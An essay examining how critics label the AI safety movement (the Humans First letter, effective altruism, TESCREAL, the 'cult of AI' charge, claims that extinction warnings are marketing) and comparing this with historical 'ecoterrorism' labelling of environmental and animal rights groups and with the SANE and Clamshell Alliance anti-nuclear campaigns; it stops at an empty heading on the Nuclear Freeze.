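Humans First, which campaigns for AI regulation among Trump's supporters, is the best example for people who use these labels. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes effective altruists' role in the group's origins. Some of Trump's allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", a moneyed campaign made to look like a popular movement.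 That is a fair question, and conservatives whom the group asks to sign should know who set it up, but Bannon's own opposition to the technology companies is real either way.

Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* uses the same origins to make a different charge, that Humans First is a "censorship vehicle" the "Effective Altruist (EA) left" built in disguise. Readers can check who incorporated the group, but the censorship charge is about its purpose, and a letter asking the government to test models before release is weak evidence for that.

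The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* is a cleaner example of disclosure. It reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has often supported EA projects, gave between $100,000 and $1 million to the Tarbell Center, whose fellows work as journalists in established newsrooms. The article is critical and argues that the money amplifies the fellows' coverage, but it adds that the host outlets put these stories through their usual fact-checking. Readers learn who paid and roughly how much, and can decide whether to trust a given story.

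The White House memo implies extremism instead. Curi and Caputo report that it brings up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" without directly tying Amodei to any of them, and that it mentions Bankman-Fried without linking him to those issues either. The memo states no connection that anyone could check, but a reader who dislikes veganism can still come away disliking Amodei, which is guilt by association in the sense described earlier.

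EA's membership makes this easy. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, 75% were white and 68.8% were male, with an average age of 32. He also notes that some effective altruists have argued for open borders. A Republican may reasonably use those figures to guess how effective altruists vote, but not to judge whether an AI system can escape its developers' control.

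The balance of money in elections had shifted by October 2026. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and Hashim and Irwin found that PACs supporting AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. A voter who distrusts concentrated funding now has reason to look at both Leading the Future and the AI safety PACs.

### TESCREAL and the "cult of AI"

Critics on the left have a label that covers even more people. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four concern using technology to transcend human limits, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres treat all seven as one bundle of ideas and connect it to eugenics and to the race to build AGI.

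The TESCREAL grouping has some historical basis, since Yudkowsky began among the Extropians, but it is a poor guide to what anybody wants today. It covers both Musk, who is building more powerful AI, and Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide shutdown. Someone may also work on AI safety because of present-day hacking or bioweapons and hold none of the seven beliefs.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, uses "cult" mainly for people who want to build superintelligence. She describes believers who expect an all-knowing machine to solve humanity's problems and hope to merge their minds with it. She says she used to think such ideas were too absurd to argue with, but changed her mind in 2025 because the people who held them had gained power. That is a good reason to examine what a billionaire believes, but the word "cult" now has two nearly opposite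 meanings. Johnston's accounts attack a "doomer cult" that wants to hold AI back, while Maréchal applies the word to people rushing to build it. A reader who sees both uses may conclude only that everyone concerned with AI is strange.

Some of her colleagues find the acronym off-putting, and she is happy to use another name, such as the writer Douglas Rushkoff's term, "The Mindset".

Critics also attack EA from two sides. Trump's officials describe it as a plot to cripple American industry, while Gyauch-Lewis argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified their wealth and power. *The New Republic* illustrated that argument with a photograph of Yudkowsky at a protest outside OpenAI.

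### Whether the warnings are marketing

Another charge, common on the left but also popular elsewhere, is that AI companies talk about extinction because it benefits them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on 15 October, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander (2026) responds to three versions of this charge. One is that the warnings are hype, meant to imply that a product powerful enough to kill everyone must be capable of office work. Another is that they distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which companies want rules that only a few large, well-connected firms can satisfy.

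He replies first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also points to people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

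This refutes the idea that the companies invented the fear. The claim "just as worried" is harder to establish, because someone would have to ask company staff the same questions. His use of Geoffrey Hinton as an example of an expert with no tie to a major AI company is also questionable, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to warn about AI.

Alexander's second reply is that the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped rival developers could cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avert one. In September 2026 he called for pacing, which is recognisably the same idea.

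This is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere. It is also awkward for him, because he was debating strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Trump's allies want to publicise that kind of history. Opponents can call him a true believer or a cynical salesman, but either charge makes the other less believable.

Alexander finally replies that such plots would be very stupid. Trump unintentionally made a similar point when he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Few have, but companies sometimes support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. In 2009, for example, Philip Morris backed federal tobacco regulation, and competitors complained that the law would protect its lead.

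A company can believe its own warnings and still prefer the version of a law that suits it, so sincerity doesn't settle whether it is seeking regulatory capture. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks it's reasonable to suspect AI companies of marketing and regulatory capture, but that their warnings still deserve attention. To test the suspicion without judging anyone's motives, a legislator can compare what a proposed rule would cost Anthropic with what it would cost a smaller competitor.

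## Historical comparison: environmentalism and animal rights

Americans were arguing over who counted as an "ecoterrorist" four decades before David Sacks wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Environmentalism and animal rights both had a few supporters who burned buildings, and opponents who gained by linking the arsonists to large, lawful organisations. Enough time has passed to see what happened to those organisations.

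### Ron Arnold and the demand for disavowal

*Ecoterrorism*, a scholarly essay from Keywords, traces the word to Ron Arnold, a writer who spent years in the environmental movement before becoming one of its fiercest critics. It follows the term from his writings into conservative media, congressional hearings and laws in most American states.

Arnold set out his case in Reason's *Eco-Terrorism* (1983). He defined eco-terrorism as deliberately destroying "the artifacts of industrial civilization" to protect the environment, a definition that didn't require anyone to be hurt or frightened. The four incidents he began with ranged in seriousness from explosions that did $6 million of damage to an electrical substation on Vancouver Island to the pulling up of survey stakes along a proposed road to an oil drilling site in Wyoming, which cost about $5,000.

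His evidence was just as uneven. A letter claimed responsibility for the substation bombing, and Canadian police thought it was authentic. Members of Direct Action, the anarchist group that sent it, later went to prison. In Wyoming, he could report only that the radical group Earth First! held a rally in the area two weeks after the sabotage and denied any involvement.

Arnold borrowed from the sociologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine, who described movements as leaderless networks of independent groups, and he did not believe in a central conspiracy. Gerlach had found that moderates use radicals to make their own demands look reasonable, which is a positive radical flank effect. Arnold concluded that moderate environmental groups "need ecoterrorists". That doesn't follow, because a group can benefit from an act it neither wanted nor knew about.

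He had already tried to make the Sierra Club, one of the largest of these groups, take a side. After a speaking tour in 1980, he advised its executive director, Michael McCloskey, to publicly disavow anyone who "by word or deed" tried to destroy industrial civilisation. McCloskey refused, answering that the club had no more duty to denounce extremists than Republicans and Democrats had to spend their time condemning the far right and far left. Arnold replied in the article that party whips constantly discipline straying members. But the Sierra Club did not have the power over outsiders who used dynamite that a whip has over members of his own party.

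Arnold had a stronger case when he complained that the club's publications had accepted articles from advocates of sabotage, since the club could choose what it printed. But the disavowal he wanted was much broader. He had been quoting environmental philosophers such as Garrett Hardin on his tour, and a ban on "word or deed" would have covered professors as well as bombers. McCloskey could have condemned only the bombings, but that probably would not have satisfied Arnold.

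Refusing did the club no visible harm. Its membership grew from roughly 180,000 to more than half a million during the 1980s, most likely because the policies of James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, alarmed conservationists. Arnold himself called Watt one of the movement's most powerful fundraisers. The club might have grown even faster if McCloskey had agreed, but there is no evidence of that in the membership figures.

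Arnold eventually had more success with legislators. In June 1998 he testified before the House Subcommittee on Crime (1998), along with a man who had written a book about infiltrating Earth First!. By then he could also cite Martha Lee, a scholar of Earth First!, who had written that more radical groups might well emerge, and that those expecting an imminent, world-changing catastrophe would be the most threatening. According to *Religion violence and radical environmentalism* (Taylor, 1998), Arnold used her forecast to support his claim that widespread ecoterror was already emerging. Opponents of AI safety could use Lee's argument in the same way, because many people in that movement also expect a catastrophe.

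### Earth First! renounces tree spiking

Earth First! began around 1980, when Dave Foreman, Mike Roselle and a few others decided that mainstream environmentalists compromised too much. It had no officers or membership list, partly because a list could help infiltrators. The Los Angeles Times article *Environmental 'Warriors' Use Radical Tactics to Make Point* reported that its newsletter had 10,000 subscribers. A spokesman for Friends of the Earth, itself once considered radical, told the paper, "They make us look moderate," and seemed pleased with the contrast.

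Earth First! was most notorious for tree spiking, hammering metal spikes into trees to damage the saws that cut them. In 1987 a saw blade hit a spike at a mill in Cloverdale, California, and badly injured a worker. Nobody proved that Earth First! had put the spike there, but the group had promoted the tactic, and its policy was to neither condemn nor condone it.

A mill worker persuaded part of the movement to change that policy. Gene Lawhorn, who worked for Roseburg Lumber in Oregon, told activists at a law conference in March 1990 that saw guards could not stop the shrapnel when a blade hit a spike. He said spiking also discredited all environmentalists, and asked the activists to renounce it publicly. About 20 Earth First! activists agreed. On 11 April, Northern California Earth First! (1990) announced the decision outside a lumber mill. Its organisers included Judi Bari, who was building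 an alliance with timber workers, and the singer Darryl Cherney.

In notes for a parallel press conference in Oregon, speakers were told to say "renounce" and not "denounce". Cherney explained that the decision could be reversed and did not bind other Earth First! groups. The organisers would ask people to stop spiking trees but would not usually condemn anyone who did it. They would also keep selling *Ecodefense*, a sabotage manual, with a disclaimer.

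If critics said the organisers had no influence over spikers, Cherney would reply that the organisers could not then be blamed for having encouraged spiking. This reply is clever but weak, because teaching strangers a technique is much easier than getting them to stop using it, and the manual was still for sale.

Even so, this was more than public relations. The organisers listened to the people at risk, accepted that they had been wrong about the danger and gave up something their supporters valued. Cherney admitted he also hoped to take "the wind out of the timber industry's publicity sails", but a group interested only in publicity would probably have written a cleaner statement.

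The decision to renounce spiking helped divide the movement. Foreman broke with the northern Californians over it and their pledge of nonviolence, and soon left Earth First!. In September 1990, the Earth First! Journal printed his letter of resignation and reported that its staff would leave by the end of the year (*Earth First! 10, no. 8*, 1990). *Split in Earth First* (1990), from the anarchist magazine Fifth Estate, adds that the two sides also disagreed about whether environmentalists should campaign on social justice. Foreman complained that the newer activists cared more for "the wild within than the wilderness without". Pacific Lumber, a logging company, quoted his remark in a press statement against them.

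Foreman himself did not stay on the fringe, so anyone who used his name in 1990 to decide who was a moderate would have had to revise that judgment by 1996. *She May Be Broken, but She Remains Unbowed*, in the Los Angeles Times, recounts that he won a seat on the Sierra Club's board in 1995. The following year he sided with the minority who thought it unrealistic for the club to support a ban on commercial logging on government land.

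### The bombing of Judi Bari's car

Six weeks after the renunciation, on 24 May 1990, a pipe bomb exploded under Bari's seat as she and Cherney drove through Oakland. It shattered her pelvis and injured him slightly. They were organising Redwood Summer, a season of protests against logging. Police arrested both within hours and told reporters that the two were eco-terrorists who had knowingly carried the bomb.

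High Country News (2002) reports that an affidavit for a search warrant placed the bomb on the floor behind the front seats, where the two would have seen it, but an FBI technician later said it had been under Bari's seat. The affidavit also described nails in the bomb as "identical" to nails in a bag elsewhere in the car, but jurors who later saw both sets could tell they were different. Prosecutors declined to bring charges after two months because they lacked evidence. The police never arrested anyone else.

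Bari died of cancer in 1997. In June 2002 a federal jury found six of the seven remaining defendants, FBI agents and Oakland police officers, liable for violating the activists' civil rights and awarded $4.4 million. The largest awards were mostly for free speech violations. A lawyer for Oakland insisted the officers had probable cause, but according to Democracy Now!, the city and the FBI later settled without appealing.

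The verdict shows how little Bari's renunciation protected her. She had publicly rejected her movement's most dangerous tactic, but investigators still treated her as the likely bomber, even though she was the one in hospital. They may have known about the renunciation and thought it insincere. Bari died five years before the jury corrected the label. The verdict does not establish who planted the bomb, and the judge barred jurors from explaining their reasoning to the press until any appeals were over.

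According to the Environment & Society Portal's *Earth First's Fight to Save the Redwoods*, the bombing swelled the activists' ranks, but much of the press coverage was unflattering. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spare the Redwoods*, an editorial from that summer, complained that reporters focused on tie-dyed activists who came across as "flakes" or "eco-terrorists", although most environmentalists in the region professed nonviolence.

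That November, Californians voted on Proposition 130, an initiative from lawful environmental groups to buy old forests and restrict logging. It lost by 52.1% to 47.9%, about 314,000 votes out of 7.4 million (UC Law San Francisco, 1990). The vote was close enough that anger at Earth First! could have decided it. But the measure also had its own problems, since it combined a $742 million bond with a ban on clear-cutting and the dismissal of the state forestry board. *Wilson Plan for Forestry Bond Backed* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that environmental lobbyists decided afterwards to keep land purchases separate from logging rules, because voters had approved bonds for parks and forests before. Voters gave even less support to Proposition 138, a rival forestry measure co-written by a former state forestry director, which won only 28.8% (UC Law San Francisco, 1990).

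### The Unabomber and the Heartland billboard

Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. His manifesto cited "anarchist and radical environmentalist journals" as evidence that opposition to industrial society was growing. Some commentators took this to mean that he was "only the tip of an iceberg" of eco-terrorist cells. A researcher who had studied radical environmentalists for five years rejected the terrorist label for them in the Los Angeles Times article *Ecologist to Unabomber?*.

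The commentators had some grounds for suspicion, since Kaczynski's last victim ran a timber industry association and his motives partly overlapped with those of radical environmentalists. But he lived alone in a Montana cabin, and reading the movement's journals did not give him a role in it. As Taylor points out, people had accused radical environmentalists of terrorism before the manifesto appeared. Kaczynski became a famous example for those who already believed the accusation.

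In May 2012, the Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put Kaczynski's photograph on a digital billboard with the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" It planned to feature Charles Manson, Fidel Castro and Osama bin Laden next. In its press release, Heartland claimed that the most prominent believers in man-made warming were "murderers, tyrants, and madmen", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartland Institute's digital billboards make bombastic comparisons*. The billboard stayed up for 24 hours.

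Even the link to Kaczynski was weak. *Bast responds to Laden et al's criticism of The Heartland Institute* (2013), a post on Scholars and Rogues, a blog hostile to Heartland, reports that Kaczynski's manifesto mentions the greenhouse effect twice but never mentions global warming.

Heartland's own side objected most effectively. *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reported that State Farm, several other insurers and the drinks company Diageo withdrew their support. Two speakers dropped out of Heartland's climate conference. One of them, the economist Ross McKitrick, wrote that Heartland could not claim to want a debate while "equating the other side to terrorists and mass murderers". The insurers had never shared Heartland's view of the climate. They had funded a separate unit that opposed subsidised flood insurance, as environmentalists also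 did, and Heartland had to spin that unit off.

Mother Jones' *Heartland Institute in Financial Crisis After Billboard Controversy* (2012) reported that the institute had lost at least $825,000 in corporate money. The blog Scholars and Rogues later counted 21 of 46 major corporate donors who had left. Heartland's president, Joseph Bast, replied that receipts had risen by about 15% in 2012 and that the number of donors had nearly quadrupled. The blog suspected that he was using the word "receipts" misleadingly.

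Bast was right about the total. Tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Heartland Institute* show the following income:

| Year | Total income |
|---|---|
| 2011 | $4.57 million |
| 2012 (billboard in May) | $5.33 million |
| 2013 | $4.78 million |
| 2014 | $6.74 million |

The billboard drove away many of Heartland's corporate donors, but other donors made up the lost money, some perhaps because of the controversy. The Heartland Institute's *Fundraising Plan* (2012), which leaked that February, had budgeted for $7.7 million, and the think tank fell about $2.4 million short. The billboard can explain only part of the gap, because the plan assumed 70% growth in one year and the leak had already exposed the donors' names. General Motors left in March, before the billboard went up. Heartland had also planned layoffs and pay cuts in 2011.

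Arnold's label had been much safer to use because he first applied it to people who had carried out bombings, then extended it to the Sierra Club. Heartland started with a belief held by a third to a half of Americans, including many of its own donors.

### Two fronts and Operation Backfire

The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) dates from 1976 and the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) from 1992. Both started in England, and neither has members in the usual sense. Anyone who damages property for either cause and follows that front's published guidelines, which include not harming people, can claim the act in its name.

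This makes membership easy to claim and almost impossible to disprove. LA Weekly collected some of the resulting mistakes. Law enforcement quickly blamed the ELF for a fire that destroyed a Maryland housing development near a wetland, but the culprit was an aggrieved security guard. News reports called three Virginia teenagers who conspired to burn cars "self-identified" ELF members. One of them had read about the ELF on a website that existed to sell advertising. A count of "ELF attacks" based on news reports would include cases like these.

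Many of the attacks were real, though. In January 2006 a grand jury in Oregon indicted 11 people for arson and other crimes at 17 sites between 1996 and 2001. The Department of Justice's *Eleven Defendants Indicted on Domestic Terrorism Charges* (2006) summarises the indictment, which followed an FBI investigation called Operation Backfire. The defendants allegedly called themselves "the Family" and claimed their attacks for both fronts. About six of the 17 targets involved animals, such as a meat-packing plant and government corrals for wild horses. Most of the others were connected to forests and timber, and one was a Colorado ski resort. Officials were right that the two fronts overlapped in this group.

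Whether arson of this kind is terrorism is a separate question. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales called the fronts "terrorist movements" in *Prepared Remarks for Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales* (2006). The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, pointed out that none of the 17 crimes had killed or injured anyone. In *Eco-terrorism or Justified Resistance?*, Vanderheiden argues that terrorism means attacks on noncombatants, and that stretching the word to cover attacks on objects confuses two different wrongs. The best reply is that fire is hard to control, so someone who burns an office at night risks harming a cleaner or firefighter inside. But that risk makes the arsonist reckless, and a court can punish recklessness severely without calling it terrorism.

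When he announced the indictment, FBI director Robert Mueller tried to protect lawful campaigners by saying there was a "clear difference" between constitutionally protected advocacy and violent crime, according to the FBI. McInnis (2002), one of the fronts' harshest critics in Congress, had made the same distinction four years earlier when he opened a House hearing as its chairman. He cited public statements, including some from environmentalists, as proof that the ELF was "on an island", and listed the mainstream environmental movement among those now "watching" it, alongside the police and Congress. This suggests that disavowal can change how a hostile official describes moderates, although McInnis could praise mainstream groups for condemning arson without supporting any of their policies.

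### Huntingdon and the animal enterprise laws

In animal rights, Congress wrote the terrorism label into law. After the ALF raided laboratories in the 1980s, research and farming organisations asked for federal protection, and in 1992 Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Protection Act, which created a crime called "animal enterprise terrorism". The crime covered anyone who physically disrupted a laboratory, farm, zoo or similar business and intentionally caused more than $10,000 of damage or loss. The original penalty was light for a crime called terrorism, with a maximum of one year in prison if nobody was seriously hurt.

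The law's main test was Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), a campaign that began in England in 1999 against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tests products on animals. Campaigners targeted the company's insurers, banks and customers to try to stop it from doing business. Many of their protests were lawful, but some campaigners sent threats or vandalised employees' homes. The American branch published names and home addresses on its website and celebrated the actions people took using this information.

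In March 2006 a New Jersey jury convicted the American organisation and six activists of conspiring to violate the 1992 law, and some of them of stalking and other crimes. The activists received between one and six years in prison. Their defenders argued that they had mainly run a website. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2009, finding that some of their posts had coordinated illegal action, including attacks on companies' computers, and that others were threats. In the same year, an English judge sentenced seven people from the British campaign to between four and 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail. The British sentences were longer on the whole, so prosecutors could treat the campaign as serious without a charge that had "terrorism" in its name.

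Lewis (2005), a senior FBI counterterrorism official, had already named the campaign and the two fronts among the most serious domestic terrorism threats in his testimony to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (*Eco-Terrorism Specifically Examining the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front*, 2007). Some people doubted this ranking at the time, including committee member Senator Jim Jeffords of Vermont, according to EBSCO's account of Operation Backfire.

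Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in November 2006, eight months after the New Jersey verdict. The Senate approved it by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote, so there is no tally of supporters and opponents. To close what its sponsors described as gaps in the old law, the act covered companies that did business with an animal enterprise, which were SHAC's main targets, and threats that put someone in reasonable fear of death or serious injury. But prosecutors had just won convictions without the new law, which weakens the argument that they urgently needed it.

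The 2006 law also exempts peaceful picketing and losses from a lawful boycott. Activists feared that prosecutors would ignore the exemptions. In 2009 the government charged four Californians over protests at the homes of university researchers, and a judge dismissed the case the next year because the indictment did not specify what they had done wrong. Five activists then sued, saying that fear of prosecution had stopped them from protesting lawfully. In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected their case, *Blum v. Holder*, because they had not shown a reasonable fear that the law would be used against them. The ruling is reassuring about what the statute permits, but it doesn't show how many people stayed home because they had heard that animal rights protest was now terrorism.

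### How far suspicion spread

In September 2010, the Justice Department's Inspector General, who investigates misconduct inside the department, published a review of how the FBI had acted on this sort of suspicion between 2001 and 2006. The review covered Greenpeace, PETA, a peace centre in Pittsburgh, the pacifist Catholic Worker movement and a Quaker activist.

FBI agents investigated PETA and several individuals to find out whether the group was funding or directing the Animal Liberation Front (ALF). They had reason to ask, since PETA had publicised the ALF's raids in the 1980s and its tax filings later showed a $1,500 payment to the Earth Liberation Front. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI broke no guidelines in opening most of these cases. But it also found that agents had kept one case open for six years, which was unreasonably long, and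 had no adequate basis for investigating one person.

Agents had less reason to investigate Greenpeace, because it has always rejected violence. They had good grounds for one investigation, into protests in Alaska that might have damaged an energy facility. But they also spent three years investigating plans for protests against Exxon and Kimberly-Clark in Texas, with little or no reason to suspect a federal crime.

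The worst consequences came from how the FBI classified its cases. It recorded some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience under "Acts of Terrorism", which put the people under investigation on a terrorist watchlist. Someone suspected of planning to trespass could therefore end up on the same list as a suspected bomber, without any official having to argue that Greenpeace was a terrorist group.

The Inspector General did not find that the FBI had chosen its targets because of their political views. In its defence, the bureau stressed to reporters that four years of inquiry had not uncovered "even a single instance" of such targeting, according to Deutsche Welle's *Secret surveillance*. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI improperly investigated activists, Justice Department review finds* (2010) is also accurate, but gives more weight to the "factually weak" evidence behind some of the cases.

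The review's cases on PETA can most plausibly be traced to the fronts, because agents were explicitly looking for a link to the ALF. But not every case in the review stemmed from concern about "ecoterrorism". After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI was looking for terrorists almost everywhere. The Pittsburgh centre campaigned against war, and an agent went to its rally on a slow day after Thanksgiving to look for suspects in international terrorism.

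### What condemnation did for the Humane Society

The Humane Society of the United States is the best test of whether condemning violence protects a moderate group. It campaigned for animals through legislation and ballot measures, and its leaders repeatedly condemned arson and threats. In August 2008, after firebombs struck one University of California scientist's home and another's car, it offered money towards a reward for catching the attackers.

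Three months later, about 63% of Californian voters approved Proposition 2, a Humane Society measure against cramped cages for hens, pigs and calves. The firebombings in Santa Cruz had clearly not destroyed support for animal welfare in the state. The society's condemnation of the attacks may have helped. It is at least as likely that few voters connected attacks on scientists with farm cages, or that voters simply liked the proposal.

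Industry critics continued their attacks. In 2002 the lobbyist Richard Berman, whose Center for Consumer Freedom takes money from food companies, had told Congress that the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front were "our own home-grown version" of foreign terrorists. Berman (2002) explicitly excluded peaceful protest. In 2010 his organisation nevertheless started HumaneWatch, a campaign solely against the Humane Society, which mainly charged that donors thought they were helping local shelters when very little of their money went there. In 2014 the society and other groups paid $15.75 million to settle with the owner of the Ringling Brothers circus, which had accused them of racketeering over payments to a witness in a lawsuit about elephants.

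Neither dispute depended on a claim that the Humane Society supported arson. Its record of condemning violence made that claim hard to sustain, and its opponents had other complaints that were easier to document. They also had more reason to attack it than to attack the ALF, because Proposition 2 changed the rules for every egg farm in California, while an arsonist could burn down one meat-packing plant.

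## Historical comparison: the anti-nuclear movement

Environmental and animal rights groups mostly had to answer for arsonists they had never controlled. Three American anti-nuclear campaigns had to deal with people who were inside them, or who opponents claimed were. SANE expelled communists in 1960, the Clamshell Alliance set rules of conduct in the late 1970s, and the Nuclear Freeze campaign argued back against President Reagan in 1982.

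### SANE and the communists

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, began in 1957, when fallout from hydrogen bomb tests was starting to frighten Americans. By mid-1958 it had about 25,000 members and more than 100 chapters (Scott, 2024, *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)*). Opponents were already calling it a tool of communism. That spring, Time's *The Atom* described SANE's best-known scientist, the chemist Linus Pauling, as a "longtime supporter of Communist-line fronts".

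On 13 May 1960, Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut questioned Henry Abrams, who was organising a SANE rally at Madison Square Garden for the following week, in a hearing on allegations that communists had planned the rally. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement* (1960) records the hearing. Abrams invoked the Fifth Amendment, the right not to testify against oneself. SANE's chairman, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, then asked him privately about his politics. Abrams would not tell him either, and Cousins dismissed him. The rally went ahead and drew nearly 20,000 people (Light, 1960, *Biggest peace rally in decade in New York*).

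Days later Dodd told the Senate about his inquiry, praised Cousins and urged SANE to purge its ranks. The board adopted a rule barring communists. Cousins later said it also covered anyone "not free to apply the same standards of independent criticism" to other countries as to the United States. Pauling resigned as a sponsor, and Robert Gilmore, a prominent pacifist, left the board. Many New York chapters resisted, so in November the national committee ended their charters and set up new neighbourhood committees, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland*. The student wing also objected to the rule and did not last much longer.

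The rule had a sensible basis. SANE wanted both superpowers to stop testing, so a member who excused Soviet tests did not share its aim, and the American Communist Party expected its members to follow Moscow. But SANE could have tested directly whether members shared its aim. When Moscow announced in August 1961 that it would resume testing, SANE published a response at once and an open letter to the Russian people in October. Both appear in Oregon State University's *Peace*, a catalogue of Pauling's papers. A chapter chairman who refused to hand out those leaflets would have shown his position without being asked whether he belonged to the party. Abrams's silence was much weaker evidence, because witnesses often took the Fifth when answering questions about themselves could oblige them to answer questions about their friends.

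Defenders of the purge point to Cousins's later work. He carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. He would have been an awkward choice for this role if Congress had suspected him of sheltering communists. In 1963 he also helped Kennedy win public support for the treaty that banned all but underground tests. Even Dodd came to support such a ban, and in May 1963 he and Hubert Humphrey introduced a Senate resolution in favour of it.

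Critics answer that SANE lost some of its best organisers in the purge and that the attacks continued. EBSCO describes Cousins's response to Dodd as "confused" and says it compromised the group's early success. In March 1961, four months after SANE had closed its New York chapters, Senator James Eastland renewed the charge that communists had infiltrated it. He cited 24 witnesses, nine of them chairmen of local New York groups who had taken the Fifth. The purge did allow SANE's political director to reply that the group had already dealt with the problem. But the historian H. Stuart Hughes, a SANE sponsor, thought the senators wanted "to discredit the whole peace and disarmament movement", and if he was right, no purge would have satisfied them. The sociologist David Riesman said it was also hard to keep communists from doing a local committee's legwork.

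Women Strike for Peace, which refused to purge communists, provides a rough comparison. In December 1962 the House Un-American Activities Committee held hearings on communists in the group, which kept no membership list. Its founder, Dagmar Wilson, told the committee she had no wish to keep communists out. Supporters brought babies and laughed during the hearings, and newspapers mocked the congressmen. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling much of the credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty. So SANE, which had purged, Women Strike for Peace, which had not, and Pauling, who had resigned over the purge, all seem to have had influence. However, defiance may have been less risky in 1962 than in 1960, and Women Strike for Peace was not asked to carry messages to Khrushchev.

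SANE declined after 1963, along with the rest of the movement. The treaty removed the most visible danger, and the historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes a general loss of public interest in nuclear weapons. "Crippled" is also too strong a word for an organisation that lasted until it merged with the Freeze campaign in 1987. The purge probably did protect Cousins's access, but it lost SANE New York organisers and students just before student protest became a force in American politics.

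### Clamshell's rules

New England activists founded the Clamshell Alliance in 1976 to stop a nuclear power plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, by occupying the building site. The alliance did not ask participants what they believed. According to Narco News, police arrested 18 people on 1 August 1976, 180 three weeks later and more than 1,400 the following May.

Everyone who took part had to train in nonviolence first. The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook* describes five-hour sessions in which a man and a woman from the August occupations led 15 to 20 recruits through discussions, role plays and songs. The recruits then formed an "affinity group", which carried its own food, shelter and medical supplies for up to four days. According to the Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook*, the alliance also gave its plans to the police, the National Guard and the power company beforehand.

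These rules served as a membership list. A person belonged to the occupation if they had trained, joined an affinity group and kept to the guidelines, and a dozen or so people who had spent an afternoon with them could vouch for it. *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?*, a Fifth Estate article contemptuous of the whole arrangement, reports that organisers encouraged occupiers with cameras to photograph anyone acting provocatively, so that they could later tell the culprit from "Clamshell people". The writer's group told Boston organisers that it would come without the training, and demanded representation on their decision-making bodies.

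Because the alliance announced its conditions before anyone broke them, a "no true Scotsman" charge would have been hard to make stick.

The discipline also made mass arrest an effective tactic. Many of the people arrested in May 1977 refused bail, and holding them cost New Hampshire tens of thousands of dollars. The state released the last 550 after 13 days. Common Dreams (2007) called this a "definitive victory" and pointed out that no American reactor ordered since that day had been completed. But utilities also cancelled the reactors they had ordered in the previous two years, which suggests that rising costs and weak demand would have stopped many projects anyway. One of the two reactors planned for Seabrook opened in 1990. Clamshell's clearest success was that other groups, such as California's Abalone Alliance, copied its methods.

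The rules helped less when members disagreed about what to do next. In 1978 state officials offered the alliance a legal rally if it called off an occupation planned for June. Its Coordinating Committee accepted without consensus from the local groups. Poster House's *Seabrook Occupation & Restoration* identifies that decision as the cause of the split. The quarrel was partly about who had the right to decide and partly about whether to cut fences. A Boston organiser had said in 1977 that "Cutting a fence is an act of violence", but many activists in the same city came to think that an occupation was impossible without it.

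According to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, supporters of fence-cutting formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook after a Clamshell congress failed to approve the tactic. The coalition tried to cut its way into the site on 6 October 1979, and its organisers called this "violence against property, not people". Clamshell kept to its own methods and blockaded the New York Stock Exchange that month to protest against investment in nuclear power.

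The line between Clamshell and the coalition soon blurred. At a convention in January 1980, Clamshell took no position on the coalition's plan to try again in May. Nella LaRosa, a Boston member, thought the weekend showed support for the idea and said things had "stiffened up and deadened", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics*. A reporter who asked that winter whether Clamshell accepted fence-cutting could not have got a clear answer. PauseAI US drew a firmer line when it broke with the founders of Stop AI, by ruling out illegal action. That standard would have excluded all 1,400 people arrested at Seabrook.

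### The Freeze and the charge of Soviet control

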